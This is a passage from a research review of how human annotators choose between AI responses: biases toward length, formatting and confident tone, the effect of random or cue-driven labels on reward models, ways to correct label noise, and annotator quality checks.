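People don't prefer an answer just because it is longer. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite answers so that, as far as possible, only one feature changed. To test length, they told it to make the answer longer and change nothing else. Three people on Prolific judged each of 100 pairs and could call a tie. They preferred the longer version only 33.7% of the time. If most of them had been choosing the longer answer out of habit, that figure would have been much higher.

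Length swayed lawyers much more in *JudgmentBench*. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal documents at three levels of quality, and lawyers compared them in pairs. The better document was nearly always the longer one. For 300 of these pairs, Claude then rewrote the weaker document to be longer than the better one, by about as much as it had been shorter before. When the 12 lawyers who had judged these pairs chose again, the share of choices that went to the better document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

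If the lawyers chose the longer document automatically in some comparisons and ignored length in the rest, the automatic choices would make up 27% of the total. In the other comparisons, the lawyers would choose the better document 60% of the time. But the new versions weren't padded copies, so a longer document may cover points that the shorter one missed, and the lawyers may have been right to value them. The researchers say they can't separate a bias towards length from improvements in substance.

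Two details suggest that lawyers used length at least partly as a shortcut. In the original comparisons, they were no more likely to choose the better document when it was much longer than when it was slightly longer, so they may have noticed which document was longer without weighing what the extra text added. They also spent a median of 1.9 minutes per pair. Each task involved three documents compared in three pairs, so at that pace it took about six minutes. That is enough time to read about 1,500 words, and the three documents together probably ran to several thousand.

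The contrast with Bharadwaj and colleagues may therefore come from differences in the texts. Padding is easy to spot in a short answer to an everyday question, but a busy lawyer can't easily tell whether an extra 600 words are useful.

In larger datasets, annotators prefer longer responses somewhat more often, up to a point. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues found that preferred responses were 3.6% longer in the multilingual subset and 19.4% longer in the code subset. They suggest that annotators expected longer responses to contain more relevant information. In *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, annotators tended to favour the longer response when the difference was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large. Hosking and colleagues likewise found that quality ratings rose with length until repetition became a problem. We would expect this reversal if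 annotators wanted a complete answer, but not if they always picked the longer response.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Bu and others (2025) in which two methods meant to remove the effect of length from reward models more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favour the longer response. This could mean that people value length on those prompts. But if failures are measured against the annotators' choices, a model that ignores length will do worse on those prompts whatever the annotators' reasons were.

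Length is also an uncertain sign of accuracy. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) cites two studies in which the later parts of a long text contained more errors, but also one in which longer descriptions did not contain more invented details.

### Lists, headings and bold type

Bharadwaj and colleagues also had GPT-4o turn prose answers into more structured ones, usually with lists. People preferred the structured version about nine times in ten, the largest effect in the study. The simplest explanation is that they find lists easier to read. However, the instructions told them to pay close attention to "the content and formatting", which probably led them to give formatting more weight.

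Technical jargon had the opposite effect, with the jargon-filled version winning only 20.9% of the time. But in a sample of real training data, a response with jargon beat one without it 54.4% of the time. Jargon in real data often comes with expert content, which may be why people choose the response. Experiments that change one feature are therefore better evidence than correlations in existing votes.

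Most of the evidence on formatting comes from existing votes. In 2024 Tianle Li, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang introduced style control, which adds length and formatting to the formula behind Chatbot Arena's rankings. It estimates how much greater length or heavier formatting helps a response in an average contest, then ranks the models with that advantage removed. The rankings changed, but the researchers couldn't tell whether they had removed a bias or a sign of quality.

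In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) extended this approach to 137,113 votes on Compar:IA, a French government site where people compare anonymous models. They adjusted for which models wrote the responses and measured each feature in standard deviations of the difference between the two responses. The last column shows how often a response with one standard deviation more of the feature than the other would win an otherwise even contest.

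| Feature | Change in the odds of winning | Share of an otherwise even vote |
|---|---|---|
| Varied vocabulary | +16.8% | 53.9% |
| Bold type | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Length | +8.3% | 52.0% |
| Headings | +6.8% | 51.6% |
| Lists | +1.7% (not significant) | 50.4% |

These figures come from a model that includes all the features at once. Their effects are hard to separate because long responses also tend to have more bold type and more lists. Without length and language in the model, the figure for bold type was about 20% instead of 11%.

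Varied vocabulary had the largest positive effect, although voters can't see it at a glance. Many of them must therefore have read at least part of the responses, or responded to something else that goes with varied vocabulary, such as more specific content.

The effect on any single vote is small, but it adds up when a model uses bold type in many of its answers. On Compar:IA's public leaderboard in July 2026, controlling for style moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

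If formatting only misled voters, removing its influence should make the ranking agree better with tests of what the models can do. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven such benchmarks, and the adjusted ranking agreed slightly less with all seven than the original did. None of the differences was statistically significant, and each benchmark covered only 10 to 38 of the models. This is weak evidence that formatting is a fair sign of quality, at least when comparing whole models.

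### Sounding certain

Hosking and colleagues provided the best-known early evidence on tone. They told five models to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if they knew it well. Crowdworkers then marked responses that contained factual errors, and the researchers checked a sample themselves.

| Instruction to the model | Marked as factually wrong by crowdworkers | Marked as factually wrong by the researchers |
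|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction on style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the style of response where the researchers found the most, even though they had been told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Responses that sounded more assertive also got higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. But the style instruction given to the models also changed what they said, since cautious responses tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. The researchers also checked only about 60 responses for each style.

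Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people on Amazon's crowdwork platform one AI explanation each of whether the behaviour in an illustrated scenario was acceptable. About three-quarters of the explanations contained a planted error. The researchers changed only the wording, using words such as "might" and "possibly" in some versions and "definitely" and "it is evident that" in others.

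With hedged wording, 50.4% of people said the explanation contained an error, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording and 40.5% for confident wording. These figures appear to include the explanations with no error, so part of the drop may reflect fewer false alarms, but false alarms were too rare to account for all of it.

Confident wording had no significant effect on how much people agreed with the AI's verdict or trusted it, so it seems to make people less likely to object without making them like the response more. When annotators compare responses, confident wording would then mainly help a response that contains an error. Park and colleagues didn't test this directly, because each person saw only one explanation.

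Other changes of tone may matter even less. In *Mind the Style* (2026), people rated a friendly chatbot and a direct one about equally on helpfulness and preference.

Confidence is a poor sign of accuracy. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) found a correlation of only 0.064 between how assertive a model's text was and a measure of the model's internal certainty. Newer models may do better, but annotators can't tell from the text alone whether a given model does.

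### When there is little else to go on

If annotators use cues because they have no view, the cues should matter more when the responses are close in quality, when the subject is unfamiliar, and when time is short and pay is low. They should matter less when annotators have to give reasons.

Some of these predictions only partly distinguish between the explanations. An annotator who uses length as a sign of accuracy should also rely on it more when she lacks the knowledge or time to check the content. If annotators rely more on cues in those conditions, that is evidence against the idea that they value the cues themselves, but it doesn't show whether they are judging quality or have no view.

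Testing closeness has a different problem. As with position, a fixed advantage in score changes more votes when the responses are close under all three explanations. A researcher therefore has to compare shifts in scores instead of percentages.

Of these studies, only *JudgmentBench* reports direct figures on closeness in quality, and they are opposite to the prediction because length had a larger effect when the documents were further apart. Lengthening the weaker document reduced preference for the better one by 31.7 percentage points when the two were two quality levels apart, and by 19.2 points when they were one level apart. The corresponding shifts in scores were about 1.4 and 0.8. However, the margins of error overlap, and the pairs that were further apart in quality also differed more in length, so this isn't strong evidence against the prediction.

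The evidence on familiarity is mixed. On *SciArena* (2025), where researchers compare answers to scientific questions, the coefficient for length was 0.141, compared with 0.25 on Chatbot Arena and 0.33 on Search Arena, where the public compares models that search the web. In *Search Arena* (2025), citations that didn't support the claim were associated with winning almost as strongly as those that did (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29), whereas the researchers on *SciArena* favoured supporting citations and penalised the others. The researchers may have known the literature well enough to tell the two apart, but the sites also differ in their questions, their models and how carefully they choose voters.

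Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the *SciArena* comparisons in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* and found no significant effect of length after adjusting for citations and content. In a second dataset of 169 comparisons by annotators with doctoral-level training, a response one standard deviation longer was 21.4 percentage points more likely to win. All 169 compared the same two models, so the effect of length may partly reflect other differences between the models. Length also strongly influenced the lawyers in *JudgmentBench*, who were experts too. Evidently, length can still influence experts when they don't have time to use their expertise.

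Longer conversations on Compar:IA offer better evidence that people rely on cues when they know little. Bold type raised the odds of winning by 15.8% when people voted after one exchange, but by only 3.1% after two or more. The effect of varied vocabulary hardly changed. People who simply like bold type should like it just as much later on, but those who use it as a sign of quality, or because they have nothing better to go by, would need it less once they had seen more of each model. However, people chose whether to continue, and those who did may have been more careful readers from the start.

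None of these experiments varied pay or time limits. The nearest evidence is from Beck and colleagues' emissions tables, where a bonus for accuracy made no clear difference to how well people caught wrong AI suggestions. Park and colleagues found that leaving out the fastest answers barely changed how often people detected errors. Neither result shows whether annotators with more time or pay would rely less on length or formatting.

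Bharadwaj and colleagues required every Prolific participant to justify their choice in writing and warned that careless submissions would be rejected. Participants turned down padding and jargon but still chose lists about 90% of the time. The study had no group that gave no reasons, so it can't show whether writing them made any difference. The requirement could even make the labels worse, because an annotator with no view who expects to explain herself has more reason to choose the response that is easiest to defend. Wu's participants readily praised responses they had rejected. Asking a random half of annotators for reasons, on pairs that differ only in length or layout, would show whether the requirement makes labels better or worse.

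## What does a reward model learn from labels without a preference behind them?

An annotator with no preference still produces a label, and the developer trains on it like any other. Its effect depends on how the annotator chose. Random choices add noise, which makes it harder for the reward model to learn what everyone else prefers. If annotators instead follow a shared cue, such as length, the reward model learns to reward that cue.

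### Coin flips and shared cues

Suppose 70% of the labels on a pair of responses come from annotators with a preference, who choose response A 80% of the time, and the other 30% are coin flips. Out of 100 labels, A gets 56 from the first group and 15 from the second, or 71 in total. The coin flips reduce the Bradley-Terry score gap from 1.39 to 0.90, but A still scores higher. Coin flips move every result towards 50% but never past it, so the order stays the same.

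If the 30% choose the longer response 70% of the time instead, the result depends on which response is longer:

| Labels on the pair | A's share of the vote | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| All from annotators with a preference | 80% | 1.39 |
| 30% coin flips | 71% | 0.90 |
| 30% lean towards length, and A is longer | 77% | 1.21 |
| 30% lean towards length, and A is shorter | 65% | 0.62 |

When two responses are equally good and the other annotators split evenly, the longer one is chosen 56% of the time. The reward model then learns a reward gap of 0.24 where none exists. With 100 labels, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so a developer might attribute the result to chance, but with 10,000 labels the margin is one point and the result looks like a firm preference.

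A cue can also change which response wins. If 55% of the annotators with a preference choose the shorter response, it gets only 47.5% of all the votes and loses. It needs about 59% of the annotators with a preference to win.

The reward model learns from patterns across many pairs of responses. Labels chosen at random share no pattern, so they tend to cancel out over a large dataset. But a tendency to choose the longer response adds up, because almost every pair has a longer response.

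Replacing 30% of labels with coin flips roughly doubles the number of labels a developer needs to find out which of two closely matched responses people prefer. It also shrinks the estimated reward gaps between responses, and wide gaps shrink the most. No response can win more than 85% of the vote if 30% of it is random, which limits the estimated gap to 1.73. A true gap of 5, perhaps between an excellent answer and a useless one, shrinks by two-thirds, while a gap of 1.39 shrinks by about one-third. With smaller reward gaps, the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point has more influence, so training changes the model less unless the developer lowers the penalty.

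### Reversing labels on purpose

Besides secretly swapping annotators' choices, Wu tested how bad labels affect reward models. He reversed the labels on a random share of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, then trained two models on the full set: DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion).

Reversing 16% of labels is equivalent to replacing about 33% with coin flips, because a coin flip matches the original label half the time.

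| Labels reversed | Equivalent share of coin flips | Fall in accuracy | Correlation between score and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.9 points | 0.22 |
| 20% | 40% | 2.5 points | 0.22 |
| 30% | 60% | 4.5 points | 0.29 |
| 50% | 100% | 17.4 points | 0.15 |

Accuracy here is the share of unseen pairs in which DeBERTa gives the higher score to the response the original annotator chose. It fell 17.4 points, to the level of random guessing.

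The average score gap shrank much sooner, halving when Wu reversed 16.3% of the labels for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. That is equivalent to replacing about 33% and 65% of the labels with coin flips. These results roughly match the Bradley-Terry formula, which predicts that a gap of 1.39 halves when 22% of the labels are reversed. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more bad labels, but these two differ in design as well as size.

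Accuracy hardly moved at first because it measures only which response scores higher, and random label errors mostly don't change that order. Wu warns that a developer who checks accuracy alone would miss the damage. With 10% of labels reversed, DeBERTa ranked 11% of test pairs differently than when it was trained on the original labels. Since accuracy fell by 0.9 points, about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. These were probably close pairs, and some of the changes may be ordinary variation between training runs.

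The original labels were noisy too. In HH-RLHF, researchers and annotators agreed only about 63% of the time. Wu infers from this that 10–15% of the labels were already wrong, but if both groups made independent errors at the same rate, about 25% would be wrong.

The reward model's scores correlated more strongly with response length as more labels were reversed, at least up to 30%. Random reversals can't teach a model to favour length, because they affect long and short responses equally. A likelier explanation is that length is easier to learn than content, so the model can still learn it from noisier labels. Wu's main comparison, a rise from 0.16 to 0.39, mixes two measures. The 0.39 is a rank correlation with 50% of labels reversed, where the ordinary correlation was 0.15. Labels contain no information at 50%, so even the rank correlation must come from the model or the training process.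 The scores were also clustered around zero, so their order meant little.

Wu then used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Choosing with the model trained on the original labels improved the answers by 0.335 on the scoring scale. Choosing with the model trained with half the labels reversed was no better than picking at random. The scores it gave the chosen answers still rose with the number of candidates, because the highest of 64 numbers tends to be higher than the highest of eight, even if the numbers are meaningless. Wu measured improvement with a reward model trained on the original labels, so the test shows agreement with that model, not with people.

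### Errors on close pairs

Annotators without a preference are probably most common on close pairs, so it matters which pairs are mislabeled. Wu again reversed 30% of the labels, but this time chose the pairs by their score gap. Reversing the pairs with the widest gaps preserved most of the learned signal, while reversing those with the narrowest gaps removed nearly all of it. DeBERTa's choice changed on 23% of test pairs in the first case and on 40% in the second, close to the 44% found when half of all labels were reversed at random.

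The Bradley-Terry formula predicts the opposite. If annotators split 50–50 on a pair, reversing their labels changes nothing, but reversing a 95–5 split teaches the model a serious error. Wu's explanation is that the model learns most from close calls, but that doesn't explain why reversing an even split would do any harm. Perhaps many of these pairs were close only for the reward model, which had not yet learned a difference that people could see, so reversing their labels reversed real preferences.

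Wu also reversed every label in the group. Annotators who guess would reverse only about half, so the labels would split about evenly between the two responses in a pair. The experiment therefore models annotators who share a misleading cue better than it models annotators who choose at random.

### Replacing labels with random answers

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) came closer to simulating non-attitudes in *Beyond Binary Preferences*. They used HelpSteer2, whose labels record the strength of each preference as well as its direction, and replaced a share of the labels with random points on the scale. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on this data and tested how often it picked the better response on RewardBench, a public benchmark.

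| Labels replaced at random | RewardBench average | Ordinary chat | Hard chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% | 94.1% | 72.8% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 93.0% | 67.8% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 89.4% | 63.6% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 87.2% | 54.8% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 54.2% | 44.1% |

The model still did well on ordinary chat when three-quarters of its labels were random, but it lost almost all its ability to judge the hard cases. Random labels seem to weaken a reward model's subtler distinctions first. The figures are somewhat erratic, though. For example, accuracy on reasoning questions was higher with 75% of labels random than with 50%.

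Misjudging the strength of a preference did far less harm. When the researchers moved every label one step up or down the scale, the average was 84.6%, about the same as with the original labels. Such a move can turn a slight preference into a tie, so annotators who are unsure how much they prefer a response pose less of a risk to a developer than annotators who aren't reading.

### Do consistent annotators give different verdicts?

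Random answers push a majority verdict towards an even split. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistent annotators also push it in one direction. They ranked the PluriHarms annotators by inconsistency ratio, which is low when a person's ratings vary little within a theme. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average on a 100-point scale. The correlation between a person's ratio and average rating was −0.65.

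According to the paper's abstract, removing inconsistent annotators shifts average ratings by over 13 points and changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Both figures are too high. The difference between the average ratings of the consistent and inconsistent halves is 13.2 points, so dropping the inconsistent half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

To reach a verdict on each prompt, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote on whether the prompt scored above 50. Drawing from the consistent half instead of from everyone changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and drawing from the inconsistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The 18.6% figure seems to be the sum of the two, 28 out of 150. Li and colleagues had also designed the dataset to include many borderline cases, aiming for 64% of prompts at the three middle levels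 of an 11-level scale. A small shift in ratings would change fewer verdicts in a dataset with more clear-cut cases.

A ceiling effect may explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. Someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has no room to be very inconsistent. The same happens at the bottom of the scale. On the pair of harmless prompts about Goldman Sachs, which averaged 6 out of 100, only 5% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart. On the two other equivalent pairs, which averaged between 48 and 80, 22% and 24% did.

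The ratio divides by the spread of each person's own ratings, which removes the simplest form of this problem, but the 100-point ceiling can still distort the ratio. Suppose a lenient annotator rates five self-harm prompts 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and five prompts on a milder theme 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. A strict annotator sees the same differences but rates every prompt 40 points higher, up to the limit of 100.

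| Annotator | Self-harm ratings | Ratio, self-harm | Milder ratings | Ratio, milder theme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 50 to 90 | 0.38 | 10 to 50 | 0.38 |
| Strict | 90, then 100 four times | 0.06 | 50 to 90 | 0.74 |

The strict annotator looks far more consistent on self-harm only because her ratings are capped at the top of the scale, and she looks less consistent on the milder theme. The ceiling could therefore produce the negative correlation if most themes have ratings near the top, but not if severe and mild themes balance out. Simulating annotators who differ only in strictness, using the real prompts, would show how much of the −0.65 correlation the ceiling can explain.

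Filtering by this ratio could remove some careful annotators, since they can have high ratios too. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

### The case that noise averages out

The best evidence that developers can tolerate noisy labels comes from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators, so they knew which response in each pair was better by that model's standard. They trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of the large model's comparisons, then used each one to choose among up to 8,192 responses to new prompts.

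The quality of the chosen responses rose with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises that square root by only 40%. In another run, the researchers added enough noise to change 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. The same curve still fitted well. For the two smaller models, it explained about 95–96% of the variation, compared with 99% without the added noise.

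They also proved an upper limit on the improvement that holds with or without noise:

Improvement ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread in quality among responses, K is how far training may move the language model from its starting point, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. A second result shows that a developer can achieve an improvement of nearly the same form, multiplied by a constant that depends on the noise. In practice, the researchers expect noisy labels to require more comparisons before the errors average out.

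This is strong evidence about one kind of noise. Both the proof and the experiment assume that errors are independent and follow the Bradley-Terry model, so errors are most common on close pairs, but the better response is still more likely to be chosen in every pair. Converse's critics took the same view of inconsistent survey answers. This assumption also explains why errors on close pairs did so little harm here and so much in Wu's experiment, which reversed the labels on those pairs instead of making them less certain, as Aouad and colleagues did.

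### Correcting for noise

A developer who knows how many labels are wrong can correct for them without collecting more. If a share ε of labels is reversed at random, then

true share = (observed share − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

In the coin-flip example, 15% of labels are wrong and A gets 71% of the votes. The formula gives (0.71 − 0.15) / 0.70 = 80%, the true preference for A. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of direct preference optimization that builds the same correction into training. The correction fails when ε is 50%, because the labels are then pure noise and the formula divides by zero. The guide puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%.

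This correction increases the error when annotators follow a cue. The two equally good responses split 56 to 44 in favour of the longer one. With ε at 15%, the formula changes 56% to 59%, which is further from the true 50%.

A correction that allows a different error rate in each direction can solve this. In the example, 21% of the labels that should favour the shorter response favour the longer one, and 9% of those that should favour the longer response favour the shorter one. The corrected share favouring the longer response is (0.56 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21 − 0.09), which is 50%. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates both rates separately for every item, so its method could in principle remove the influence of length.

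But a developer can't estimate the rates from the labels alone. A 56–44 split would look the same if 56% of people sincerely liked the longer response. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the rates are "generally unidentifiable from noisy feedback alone", and set aside 5% of the training data as trusted labels to estimate them.

They tested this on HelpSteer, an older dataset of rated responses, and measured R², where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average. Ordinary training on noisy labels scored −0.187, correcting with a single error rate scored 0.100, and the full method scored 0.343. Language models trained with the corrected reward model also scored higher on safety tests. One model's score on the HarmBench benchmark rose from 0.665 to 0.794.

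Trusted labels may not account for most of the gain, since the method from *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reached 0.286 in the same comparison without any. However, Pan and colleagues created the noise themselves by reversing labels at rates that depended on another model's predictions. They also worked with ratings of single responses and left comparisons between two responses to future research.

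Other tests resemble the problem of shared cues even less. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes reversing the labels on a fixed share of randomly chosen pairs as a standard protocol. A method can pass that test and still fail when annotators all lean towards the longer response. Robust methods can also do worse than ordinary training when the labels are good, as they did in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) when the researchers added no noise.

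### Whose preference counts as the true one?

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that richer noise models could fit inconsistent labels, but argue that a single model of noise would make it harder to distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences. They add that inconsistency is biased towards leniency, which standard noise models handle badly. The ceiling problem weakens that second argument. The arithmetic of length is a better argument against a single noise model, because it shows that the right correction depends on why annotators chose as they did.

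Every correction also assumes that a true label exists. An expert can supply one for a medical dose. But Pan and colleagues illustrate noise with two appropriate replies, one offering practical help and the other reassurance. They suppose the "true preference" favours the practical reply, and count annotators who value emotional support more as a source of error. Those annotators may have a stable preference that differs from the one the developer chose as the standard.

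Treating annotators' disagreement as error is reasonable if their job is to judge as the designers would, but if their job is to represent the public, correcting for it removes some of the opinions the developer wanted to collect. When nobody has a preference between the two replies, asking an expert for a trusted label only adds another answer with no preference behind it.

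## Which changes to labelling help?

Correcting labels after they are collected depends on knowing why annotators chose as they did. Survey researchers put more effort into preventing poor answers and identifying the people who give them than into correcting the answers afterwards. AI developers already use several of these methods, but most of the evidence that they work comes from surveys.

### Making the choice easier

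If people satisfice more when a task is hard, clearer instructions should help. Eckman and colleagues summarise the guidance for surveys, which says that questions should be written at or below an eighth-grade reading level and include any definitions. Survey organisations may spend months testing drafts, partly by interviewing people about how they understood each question. Eckman and colleagues suspected that the same care would improve labels, but in 2024 they knew of no research on it. Clearer instructions also can't make the responses being labelled any easier to follow.

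The case for shorter sessions is weaker, since the evidence on fatigue is mixed in both surveys and labelling. A short session also doesn't guarantee good labels. The task in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* took about half an hour and paid $14 an hour, but the researchers discarded 151 of 972 judgments (16%) because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour.

Developers can also show annotators responses that differ more. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, did this for Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in five countries. Responses sampled from a language model tend to express much the same values, so the researchers told the model to write a set of responses "that represent diverse values". On their test prompts, the share of four-response sets with at least one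 response reflecting traditional values rose from 15% to 60%.

More varied responses also made values easier to teach. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to favour "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security. The trained model beat the original on those values 81% of the time when it learned from varied responses, and 51% of the time when it learned from ordinary ones. But GPT-4o both chose the preferred responses and judged the results. The experiment shows that similar responses limit what a model can learn, but not whether people choose more consistently between different ones. They probably do when one response is clearly better, but responses that differ in several ways could also leave more annotators unsure which to choose.

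### Speed and attention

Some online surveys show people who answer too fast a message asking them to slow down. Eckman and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which such messages slowed people down without making them abandon the survey, and suggest trying the messages in labelling. Slower labels aren't necessarily better, so a developer would need to show the messages to a random half of annotators and check whether that half did better on pairs with a known answer.

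Timing records can show that someone labelled too quickly to have read the responses. At 250 words a minute, two responses of 1,700 characters each take over two minutes to read, so a label given after 20 seconds is suspicious, unless the first line of one response contained an obvious error. The records are less useful for detecting whether people thought about what they read. In Wu's experiment with swapped responses, people who hadn't noticed a swap took about as long over their explanations as they did over genuine ones. Eckman and colleagues also warn that such detailed records raise privacy concerns.

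Attention checks in surveys often tell people which answer to give, such as "Choose yellow below". In labelling, developers more often insert items with known answers. Triantafyllopoulos and Ipeirotis (2026), in *Learning to Pay Attention*, object that checks lengthen a survey, add to people's mental load and can change how they answer the other questions. Using nine survey datasets, they tried instead to identify inattentive people from their ordinary answers. A model learned which answers usually go together and flagged people whose answers fitted the pattern badly. This worked best in surveys with several overlapping questions on the same subject, where even a simple linear model did well.

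Most preference datasets lack that overlap because annotators see different prompts. Developers could create it by giving many people the same pairs. Zhang and colleagues did this for 2,582 prompts, each labelled by at least ten people. But a method that flags unusual patterns may also flag careful annotators with unusual tastes.

### The checks behind Community Alignment

Zhang and colleagues used more of these remedies than most projects. The labelling company paid annotators by the hour, at $28 to $90, so they gained nothing by rushing. They were instructed to rely only on their own opinions and ignore what the company might value. Each annotator first completed ten practice tasks, all multi-turn conversations.

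In this training phase, 9.4% of tasks were attention tests in which only one response was relevant. For example, the responses to a request for a school science essay might be an essay, a recipe, a joke and a message about booking a cruise. The researchers removed anyone who failed two or more tests. They also organised annotators into groups of up to 500 from one country, and a group could start the main collection only after passing at least 85% of its tests.

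These thresholds are fairly lenient. Someone who did only the ten required tasks would have seen about one test on average, so few people could have failed two during training. A person choosing at random among four responses fails 75% of the time, so a group with a fifth of its members choosing at random could still meet the 85% threshold if everyone else passed.

As a second check, annotators explained in writing every choice they made during training and 28% of their choices in the main collection. Auditors rated samples of the explanations as low, medium or high in quality, and a group could move on only if at least 85% were medium or high. In the main phase, the researchers removed people who repeatedly gave poor explanations, pasted in text or seemed to be using AI to write them. In total, they removed more than 350 annotators who had failed several checks.

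Zhang and colleagues don't compare the labels before and after these removals, so the effect on quality is unknown. The checks probably caught many people who weren't reading. An audit of written reasons is less likely to catch someone who read both responses and had no preference. One of Wu's participants chose a response explaining how Lucifer became associated with the planet Venus. When the page showed the rejected response instead, the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information", although it called Lucifer a planet. An auditor looking for detailed reasons could easily have accepted the participant's reason.

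### What repeated items cost

Repeating some pairs is the most direct check on whether preferences are stable. Ghafouri and colleagues propose three levels of testing:

| Level | What the developer does | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lightweight | Repeats 5–8% of each annotator's items, at least 20 items apart | 5–10% |
| Targeted | Also writes alternative wordings for 10–15% of items | 15–25% |
| Research-grade | Repeats 20–30% of items after one or two weeks, tests wording and order, compares groups of annotators and interviews 10–20 people | Over 50% |

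In their example, 10,000 labels at 50 cents each cost $5,000, and repeating 5% of them adds $250. Some of the other estimates look too low. They allow two to four hours to write 1,000 pairs of alternative wordings, which is 7 to 14 seconds per pair. They also write that the research-grade scheme roughly doubles the cost of annotation, but their summary puts the increase at 50%.

How much repeats add to the workload also depends on how many items each person labels. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which adds 1% for someone who labels 2,000 items, as in their example. The median annotator for Community Alignment made 67 comparisons, so the same number of repeats would have added 22–30%.

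Even 20 repeats are a blunt test of one person. Suppose a developer flags everyone who gives the same answer on fewer than 14 of 20 repeated pairs, and swaps the sides each time:

| Annotator | Chance of repeating a choice | Chance of being flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 50% | 94% |
| Has a steady preference, with a score gap of 1.5 | 70% | 39% |
| Has a steady preference, with a score gap of 2.1 | 80% | 9% |
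| Always picks the left response | 0% | 100% |
| Always picks the longer response | 100% | 0% |

The test catches nearly everyone who guesses or chooses by position, but it also flags many annotators only because they were given close pairs. It misses everyone who chooses by length, and those annotators do more harm than guessers.

This helps explain why filtering might not improve a reward model. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels come from people who guess. On close pairs, the full set is then worth about as much as 810 labels from people with a preference. If people with a preference repeat 80% of their choices, filtering removes most of the guessers and 9% of everyone else, and the remaining labels are worth about 816. If they repeat only 70%, the remaining labels are worth about 540, much less than the unfiltered set. Ghafouri and colleagues call it "an open empirical question" whether filtering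 or weighting by consistency improves reward models.

Developers can reduce these losses by repeating pairs with a fairly clear winner, where people with a preference should nearly always give the same answer. They can also test people before the main collection, to avoid paying for thousands of labels they later discard. Repeats are useful even if nobody is removed. The 75 repeats in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were too few to assess individuals, but they showed which type of label to rely on.

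### Whose views a filter removes

Removing inconsistent annotators can change the opinions in the data as well as the data's quality. In PluriHarms, a consistency filter would have favoured stricter judges of harm. It probably wouldn't have singled out any particular demographic group, since Ghafouri and colleagues found no demographic trait that predicted inconsistency well.

Other requirements can affect some groups more than others. Zhang and colleagues required annotators in all five countries to know some English, because the instructions were in English and auditors had to read the explanations. The researchers warn that the data may not represent places where people speak no English. Annotators over 55 struggled with the labelling tool, needed help by video call, and often finished late or left work incomplete. They made up 8% of the annotators in France, compared with 17% of a subset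 that the researchers later balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

Suppose 800 annotators prefer blunt answers and 200 prefer gentle ones. If a check on written English removes 5% of the first group and 40% of the second, the share who prefer gentle answers falls from 20% to 14%. A pollster would give the remaining 120 people more weight, but this works only if they have the same preferences as the 80 who were removed.

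Keeping random labels wouldn't represent those 80 people either, because a random choice contains no information about what they want. It would be better to find out whether they need a translation, a simpler tool or more time.

The objection also depends on the annotators' role. Selecting people who agree with the researchers, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, makes sense when annotators are, in Coyne's terms, extending the designers' judgment. If the annotators are supposed to speak for the public, selecting them this way excludes people for disagreeing with the researchers.

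### Teaching annotators a standard

Developers can also train annotators to judge in a particular way. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simple game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and earns 50 points for reaching its goal. People learned the scoring, watched pairs of short routes and chose the route they preferred from each pair.

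The researchers tried to get people to judge routes by one of two standards. "Partial return" adds up the points earned during the route. "Regret" measures how far the vehicle's moves fell short of the best available ones. The two can conflict, because a route may earn more points while heading the wrong way.

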